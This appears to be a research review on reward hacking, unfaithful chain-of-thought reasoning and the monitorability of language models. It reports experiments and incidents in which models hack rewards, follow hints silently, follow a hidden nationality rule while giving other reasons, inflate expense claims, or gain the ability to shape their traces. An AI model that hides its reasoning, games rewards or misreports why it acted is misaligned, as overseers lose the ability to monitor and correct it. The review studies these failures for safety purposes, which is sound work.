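Filtering can still be useful. Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks, which made up 1.2% of their data, before fine-tuning and then ran the same reinforcement learning. Hacking stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the problems without hacking, the best result of any method they tried.

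Askin and colleagues describe the opposite result in earlier work on production training, where filtering out reward-hacking episodes did not remove the misalignment that followed. The results may differ because the remaining samples came from different sources. In Khalifa and colleagues' data, o4-mini cheated only occasionally, when it could not find a solution, so its other samples were presumably honest attempts. Samples from a model that hacks habitually, or has been told to hack, may still reflect the aim of hacking even when the outputs contain no hack.

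If this is right, developers should look at how often a model hacked before filtering, as well as how many hacks are left afterwards. Two datasets with no hacks left in them could have different effects on training if one came from a model that hacked 1% of the time and the other from a model that hacked 28% of the time.

### Misaligned traces beyond coding

Other work supports the idea that a model can learn an aim from a reasoning trace, but seldom isolates the trace's effect. Much of it concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. For example, a model fine-tuned only on insecure code may endorse extremist politics.

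*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports more emergent misalignment in runs where the model reasoned about its hacks. This fits the view that reasoning about an aim helps it spread. But those runs also lacked a penalty that other runs had, and the models' outputs included real hacks, so the reasoning was not the only difference. Reinforcement learning can also change what a model writes in its traces, which makes cause and effect harder to separate.

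Even ordinary reasoning data can affect alignment. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) fine-tuned models on mathematical, logical and common-sense reasoning and found that they generally became more likely to comply with harmful requests on two safety benchmarks, though a model with 1 billion parameters improved on a third. Experiments on misaligned traces therefore need a comparison model trained on ordinary traces. Otherwise, researchers may attribute an effect of reasoning data in general to the aim expressed in the traces.

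The most direct evidence from outside reward hacking comes from *Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026). They altered the reasoning in training examples but left the questions and correct answers unchanged. Training on these examples changed models' behaviour on tasks absent from the training data.

How far such an aim spreads probably depends on the model. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers fine-tuned several models on 371 examples of 13 kinds of hack and tested them on 13 new kinds. When asked to look for hacks, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of them. Without being asked, GPT-OSS hacked about a quarter of the time and Qwen less than 5% of the time. The training examples contained actual hacks, so the experiment does not test the effect of traces alone. But the difference between the two models is a reason to repeat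 the GPT-4o-mini experiment on models from other developers, since all four models in it came from OpenAI.

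## Whether a model's own traces become less reliable accounts

Developers look for aims such as reward hacking by reading a model's traces, and this works only if the traces are faithful. One argument holds that mismatched training data makes them less so:

1. The training data contains many traces that do not give the real reason for the answer.
2. A model trained on this data learns that relation between trace and answer, as well as the style of the traces.
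3. Later training does not undo it.

Turpin and colleagues made an early form of this argument in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They suggested that models give unfaithful explanations partly because they learn from human explanations, which often omit or misreport causes, and partly because training on human preferences may favour explanations that merely look good. Researchers still disagree about how much each cause matters.

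### Hint tests and editing tests

In a hint test, researchers ask a multiple-choice question twice, once plainly and once with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. They keep the cases where the model switched to the hinted option and check whether the trace gives the hint as a reason. The score is

F = (switches whose trace credits the hint) / (all switches to the hinted option)

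If 100 answers switch and 30 of their traces give the hint as a reason, F is 30%. A trace that only mentions the hint usually doesn't count.

Some of the switches would have happened anyway, because models sample their answers. Suppose a model switches to the hinted option on 25% of questions when it sees the hint, and on 5% when researchers ask again without one. Then about a fifth of the switches were not caused by the hint, so there is no influence to mention in their traces. A measured score of 30% would correspond to 37.5% of the switches that the hint caused. Even a perfect score would only show that the model's traces include this one cause.

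An editing test changes the trace and checks whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues' truncation experiment was one example, and other versions insert a mistake or paraphrase the text. These tests measure how much the answer depends on the trace, so a faithful trace can fail them if the model also did the calculation internally.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) uses several kinds of evidence to assess Claude Mythos Preview, a model released to a limited group of customers in April 2026. Anthropic has little confidence that any leading model describes its reasoning completely and accurately. It makes the weaker claim that if a trace leaves something out, the model is probably not using the trace to reason about it over many steps. Any reasoning about what was left out would have to fit into the single pass through the layers that produces each token. In one test, replacing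 the model's traces with paraphrases did not hurt its performance on mathematics problems, so their exact wording was not carrying hidden information.

Some important thoughts can fit into a single pass, though. The news outlet Transformer reported in *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* that, in about 29% of behavioural test transcripts, tools for reading the model's internal activity indicated that it suspected it was being tested, though it did not say so in its trace.

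### What unfaithful text can teach

The audits of training data counted wrong steps, which differ from false reports of how an answer was reached. Nobody can count unfaithful traces from the text alone, but there are surely many. People misreport the causes of their choices, as shoppers did when they explained choosing between identical stockings, and the writer of an answer-conditioned trace can claim to have discovered something that was in the prompt.

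It is less clear that a model can learn unfaithfulness from such traces. Suppose a writer copied 17 from an answer key and then wrote "48 ÷ 4 = 12, and 12 + 5 = 17". This trace is unfaithful, but a student model is trained only on the question, the trace and the answer, so it learns to derive 17 before answering 17. Given a new question and no key, it may find the answer by writing the derivation. Training on good rationalisations could therefore make a student rely more on its traces.

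A trace that does not lead to its answer has the opposite effect, because the student can lower its loss only by getting the answer some other way. Models trained on swapped maze logs learned to do this. So did the tiny arithmetic models of Wang, Alazali and Zhong, but only when the share of wrong steps passed a critical level. The argument from data is therefore strongest for traces that are mismatched as well as unfaithful, and it may hold only when there are many of them.

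Even valid traces could teach a model to leave out a hint if the training text also showed the hint. For example, a web page might print the answer key above a worked solution that never refers to it. A model trained on many such pages would learn that explanations don't usually mention an answer printed nearby. STaR's hinted traces don't teach this directly, because Zelikman and colleagues removed the hint before training on them.

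Nor does clean data guarantee good traces, since the iGSM model that trained only on valid traces wrote many invalid ones on harder problems.

### One model at four stages

Arav Dhoot tested four public checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open model, to see whether faithfulness changed during training. The checkpoints came from the end of pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. DPO trains the model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely and the other less likely.

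He chose 100 exam questions that the pretrained model had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts. Before each question, he put a block of invented metadata that listed a wrong option as the answer. Each checkpoint attempted each question 20 times. When an attempt followed the hint, another model judged whether its trace concealed the hint's influence.

| Checkpoint | Followed the wrong hint | Concealed its influence, among those that followed |
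|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | about 10% | highest of the four |
| Supervised fine-tuning | nearly twice as often | 43% |
| DPO | slightly less often than after fine-tuning | above 50% |
| Reinforcement learning | least often | about the same as after DPO |

The high rate of concealment after pretraining mostly reflects the model's failure to write a normal trace, rather than an attempt to hide anything. In 85% of the cases counted as concealment, the model wrote at great length, often repeating the question, without engaging with the metadata. In another 9% it answered first and reasoned afterwards, and in 6% it wrote no trace. The pretrained model is therefore not a usable baseline, and the fall in concealment after fine-tuning may mostly reflect the model learning to write a normal trace.

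The changes after fine-tuning are more informative. The fine-tuned model often worked out the right answer, pointed out that the metadata disagreed, and reluctantly gave in. After DPO, this open doubt disappeared. In 42% of the cases reviewed, the trace quietly changed a number, a sign or a step so that the calculation reached the hinted option. In 63%, it reinterpreted the question to make that option correct. (Some traces did both.)

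Dhoot also had the checkpoints answer without writing a reasoning trace. Writing a trace reduced hint-following by 11 percentage points after fine-tuning and by 13 after reinforcement learning, but made no clear difference after DPO.

These results fit poorly with the simple view that training data makes traces unfaithful, because concealment was lowest after the stage devoted to imitating examples. They also fit poorly with the view that rewarding answers makes traces unfaithful, because concealment hardly changed during reinforcement learning. But the experiment doesn't test either view properly. It didn't vary the share of mismatched traces in the fine-tuning data, and DPO trains the model on both example text and a preference between examples.

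The concealment rate can also be misleading, because it covers only the answers that followed the hint. If the fine-tuned model followed the hint 19% of the time, it did so silently in about 8% of all attempts. A later checkpoint that followed the hint 12% of the time and concealed it in 55% of those cases would silently follow it in only about 7% of all attempts, despite its higher concealment rate. Dhoot found a broadly similar pattern on 60 questions from another dataset, but all the results come from one series of models. He recommends using controlled training datasets to find out which features of each stage matter.

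### How much different models rely on their traces

Training on many mismatched traces should also make models rely less on their own traces, if it teaches them that traces don't determine answers. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared this reliance in three groups of models: instruction-tuned models, which had learned from example responses and human feedback; reasoning models, which had also gone through reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks; and smaller models distilled from DeepSeek's R1.

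The questions were multiple-choice and mostly about common sense or logic, where traces often give little benefit. The researchers divided each trace into N steps and calculated

cᵢ = P(final answer | question and first i steps), for i = 0 to N

If this probability hardly changes during the trace, the model may have settled on its answer before it wrote the trace. If it rises, the trace probably helped produce the answer.

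The distilled models gave a different answer after the trace than before it in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for instruction-tuned models and 24% for reasoning models. However, the reasoning models' changes more often corrected a wrong answer.

This is some evidence against a strong version of the argument from data. DeepSeek chose the traces for distillation largely by whether their answers were correct, so they probably included a fair number of mismatched ones. If such data taught models to ignore their traces, the distilled models should have relied on theirs the least. But these models were also less certain before they started writing, which left more room for the answer to change, and they weren't trained on human feedback, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the traces.

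Lewis-Lim and colleagues also ran hint tests. In some distilled models, traces that never acknowledged the hint still raised the probability of the hinted answer step by step. In the reasoning models, this probability was usually high from the start, even when the trace credited the hint. An editing test would tend to pass the distilled models' traces and fail the reasoning models', while the hint test does the reverse.

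### Reward without bad data

Rewarding a model for correct answers could also make its traces unfaithful, even if every trace in its training data was faithful. Arditi and colleagues tested this in *Do models say what they learn?* with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model. The model read descriptions of people applying for $5,000 loans, wrote its reasoning, and recommended approval or rejection. In the main experiment, the answer counted as correct was to approve every Canadian and reject every American.

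They trained the model with GRPO, giving it up to 2 points for the correct recommendation and 1 point for the right format. The content of the trace didn't affect the reward. The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps. On 2,000 new applications, it followed the rule about 99.5% of the time but never gave nationality as a reason. The word "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of its responses, usually in a summary of the application, compared with 42.8% before training.

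The traces instead interpreted other facts to fit the decision. Two applications described the same 65-year-old administrator, whose expenses exceeded his income by $1,090, and differed only in his nationality. The model called the deficit a minor concern when he was Canadian, but when he was American it treated the deficit as a sign of financial strain and recommended rejection.

A simplified calculation shows why the model might never learn to mention nationality. Let p be the probability that a trace cites it, and let a single parameter θ control p through the usual logistic function. If R₁ is the average reward when the trace cites nationality and R₀ the average when it doesn't, then

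d(average reward)/dθ = p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀)

If p is zero, training does not encourage such traces, however well they would work. If p is 1%, training encourages them about 25 times less strongly than if p is 50%. Once the model can apply the rule without citing it, R₁ equals R₀ and training no longer encourages such traces.

Arditi and colleagues' results with other rules, based on attributes such as age and income, roughly fit this account. The model tended to cite the relevant attribute more often after training if citing it had been correlated with correct recommendations before training, and less often if citing it had been correlated with wrong ones. Both changes were modest.

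### Leftover reasoning

The essay *Vestigial reasoning in RL* proposes that some reasoning in traces is left over from training. Reinforcement learning makes text more common if it accompanies rewarded answers, whether or not it helps produce them. Once a model can find the answer internally, text that used to help may remain because nothing removes it.

As a test, Arditi made the trained loan model give its recommendation immediately. It followed the nationality rule 73.6% of the time with the original instructions and 81.3% with instructions that asked only for a recommendation. The essay concludes that the model could do the work without its trace most of the time. But guessing would be right about half the time. If the model knew the answer in a share k of cases and guessed in the rest, then

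k + (1 − k)/2 = accuracy

and k would be only 47% with the original instructions and 63% with the shorter ones. These may be underestimates, because the model had no practice at answering without a trace.

Another test suggests that the loan traces influenced the model's recommendations. For 1,200 responses whose traces didn't mention nationality, Arditi and colleagues switched the nationality in the application, kept the trace unchanged, and asked the model for a new recommendation. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. If the model had ignored its traces, nearly all the recommendations should have flipped.

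The two tests are compatible if the model can use nationality directly but usually follows a trace when it has one. In that case, nationality influences how the trace describes the applicant's finances, and that description then influences the recommendation. The trace is unfaithful because it omits the original cause, but the model still relies on the trace.

A researcher who replied to the essay described a clearer case of leftover reasoning. He had rewarded a model for larger expense claims and penalised it for writing down plans to lie. The model still inflated its claims after writing innocent-looking traces, and deleting the traces did not change this. Another reply questioned whether such text would remain if training penalised long traces. The essay's author thinks a length penalty would probably remove it, but might also lead models to pack reasoning into text people can't read.

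The loan experiment is good evidence that training on mismatched traces is not necessary at the stage where a new bias appears, but it doesn't rule out an effect of earlier data. The chat model's earlier training may have discouraged it from citing nationality, so p may have started near zero for that reason. Arditi and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment on models without such training. The maze experiments provide a partial comparison. In those, reinforcement learning made traces less valid in a model that had trained only on correct ones, but validity is not the same as faithfulness.

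### Penalties on outputs

A developer can change a model's traces without ever grading them. Suppose an output a earns a reward R(a) for the task and a penalty c(a) for containing something undesirable. Training then moves the parameters in the direction

∇J = E[ (R(a) − c(a)) · (∇ log p(r | q) + ∇ log p(a | q, r)) ]

The penalty depends only on the output, but it also multiplies the term for the trace r. Traces that tend to lead to penalised outputs therefore become less likely. Because the same parameters produce both the trace and the output, a habit the model learns for its outputs may also carry over to its traces.

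A group of researchers tested for this spillover in three tasks, averaging ten runs for each condition. In one, Qwen3-8B had to submit an answer that it could reliably find only by reading the program that checked it, and the researchers penalised outputs that referred to that program. In another, Qwen3-4B answered questions whose correct options were random, with a hint that gave the answer away, and the researchers penalised outputs that mentioned the hint. In both tasks, the models kept using the program or hint but mentioned it less often in their traces.

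In the third task, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model factored the derivatives of polynomials, and the penalty applied to outputs that contained the fully expanded derivative. The expanded derivative also disappeared from the traces. The researchers accept that the model may have stopped using it, so they do not count this as concealment. The result still shows that a penalty on outputs can change what a model writes before them.

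The researchers tried a remedy for each route. One had separate models write the trace and the output, and the other removed the penalty from the trace's part of the gradient. Together, the remedies eliminated spillover in the first task and most of it in the polynomial task, with little loss of reward. In the hint task, the combination left the reward close to zero, so it isn't a general solution yet.

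In all three tasks, the models could succeed without writing down the penalised material. The results are consistent with other evidence that models keep writing out steps they need. But penalties for outputs that look bad are common in training, so spillover could affect many models whose developers did not intend to train their traces.

### Accidental grading of traces

If a grader can see a model's traces, training may teach the model to write traces that the grader scores highly. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to avoid this, and both have made mistakes.

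Anthropic disclosed that an error had let reward code see the traces in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected episodes involved operating computers through a graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The code sometimes included preference models, which score responses by how much people are likely to prefer them. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the error significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thinks it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets.

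Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes an earlier error of this kind in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought). It affected fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. Redwood also describes a miscommunication that exposed the traces of Claude Opus 4.

Redwood points out that inspecting 100 random grader inputs would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of inputs contain a trace, the chance that a sample of 100 includes at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or 99.98%. For an error that affects 0.01% of inputs, the chance is only 1%, so catching the smaller error would have required an automatic check. One such check is to change only the trace and see whether the reward changes.

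OpenAI built a system to detect graded traces and found that some of its own models had been affected. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines this account. In GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader handled 1.5% of the training attempts. Giving the grader access to traces had no easily measurable effect on its scores, and OpenAI's measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected stages. OpenAI retrained a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on this measure, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

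Redwood largely accepts OpenAI's conclusion that serious harm is unlikely. The reviewer estimates that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would have felt on learning of the error. His remaining concern is about rare but important statements that could be missed in an average score. Suppose a model mentions a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts and the grader penalises only those. The penalty would apply to 15 attempts in a million, too few to move the average, yet the model might learn to stop mentioning the goal. The review multiplies the same percentages but gets a figure ten times as high. The reviewer puts the chance that the error suppressed concerning statements of this kind at perhaps 3%.

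OpenAI also ran experiments in which grading the traces left various properties of those traces unchanged. Most of these experiments had more affected samples than any released model did. Redwood finds the experiments convincing for the properties OpenAI tested, but notes that a tendency to mention misaligned goals might change faster or slower.

Redwood suspects that training new models on text from older ones, and spillover from outputs, may matter more than the accidents. Anthropic acknowledges that it fine-tuned Mythos Preview early on using transcripts from earlier models. Those models had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models with some incentive to keep harmful content out of their traces. Rewards used to train an old model could therefore still affect a new one through its data. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into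 traces than OpenAI's do, largely because of training pressure other than these accidents. He thinks early fine-tuning examples may also contribute if they show a model clearly doing reasoning that its trace leaves out.

### An experiment to separate data from reward

The rewards used to train older models can influence new models through their training data, so comparing commercial models can't show how much rewards and data each contribute. A controlled experiment could measure this with something like the loan task, where researchers decide what determines the correct answer.

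They would start with a single pretrained model and write two sets of fine-tuning examples with the same loan applications, the same answers and traces of similar length. The traces in one set would cite the attribute that determined the answer, while those in the other would rely on irrelevant details. They would fine-tune one copy of the model on each set, then train two versions of each copy further. One version would be rewarded for correct loan recommendations, and the other would be trained for the same number of steps with rewards for a task unrelated to loans.

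All four models would then take hint tests on new kinds of questions. Let U(d, w) be the share of hint-driven answers whose traces don't credit the hint, where d is 1 for misleading training traces and 0 for honest ones, and w is 1 with the loan reward and 0 without it. Then

effect of data = U(1, 0) − U(0, 0)

effect of reward = U(0, 1) − U(0, 0)

If later training fails to undo the effect of the data, U(1, 1) should remain higher than U(0, 1). If reward is the main cause, U(1, 1) and U(0, 1) should be similar and both well above U(0, 0).

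The effects of fine-tuning data and reinforcement learning may also depend on each other. A model fine-tuned on honest traces is already likely to cite the real reason when reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can preserve that habit. If the model was instead fine-tuned on misleading traces, it rarely cites the real reason, and the earlier calculation implies that rewarding answers will do little to change this. In that case, the fine-tuning data would determine whether the model cites the real reason, which could also explain the original loan result.

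Pretraining already exposes every model to many human explanations, so this design would measure only the effect of fine-tuning data. To measure the effect of pretraining too, researchers would have to train small models from scratch on text with known causes. They should also include a version with a penalty on outputs, to measure spillover separately.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and stated in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A model is more monitorable when an observer can better predict its relevant behaviour by reading its traces.

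OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which an observer model reads Astra's trace and answers a question about its behaviour, such as whether a hint influenced its answer or whether it tried to exploit a reward. The score reflects how often the observer detects the behaviour and how often it correctly reports its absence. Most of the decline in Astra's score came from traces that were shorter, or sometimes empty, and left out the evidence the observer needed.

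With longer traces, the gap mostly closed. It remained in two sets of tests, one on destructive actions and one on health questions that included a patient's opinion. In both, changing the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its traces gave seemingly independent reasons, which is the same kind of unfaithfulness that hint tests measure. Astra was easier to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol from its actions alone, but generally harder when the observer could see both actions and traces.

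Astra can also control the content of its traces much better than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 Thinking. When instructed to write only in lower case, for example, or to follow similar constraints, it complied in 60.9% of traces between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% of traces of that length, and GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%. Unlike in earlier models, this ability grew markedly during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is still investigating why, but reports that Astra's ability to solve problems without a reasoning trace increased alongside it. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated Astra's time horizon for solving mathematics problems without a trace at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

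This pattern is consistent with the explanation that reward does not encourage a model to write down what it can compute internally. Architecture is another possible cause. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly, allowing more computation before each token. Several safety experts told Fortune they feared that other companies would take the technique further, but they were not necessarily worried that it had made Astra itself harder to monitor. OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain the difference in control over traces.

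OpenAI is also "fairly confident" that there was no significant direct grading of Astra's traces. Such grading is therefore unlikely to explain Astra's greater control over its traces, but spillover from outputs or traces inherited from earlier models could still explain it. Keeping traces away from automated graders may be necessary to keep them monitorable, but not sufficient.

OpenAI has published datasets and code for many of its monitorability tests and added results for earlier models to their system cards. It is also looking for ways to reverse the increase in models' control over their traces, and for alternatives to trace monitoring, such as monitoring a model's internal activity. Tomek Korbak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote in a post quoted by The Stack that monitoring traces currently has "no good substitute". OpenAI says it will not accept further losses of monitorability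 beyond a limit unless it has new ways to show that its models remain aligned outside training.
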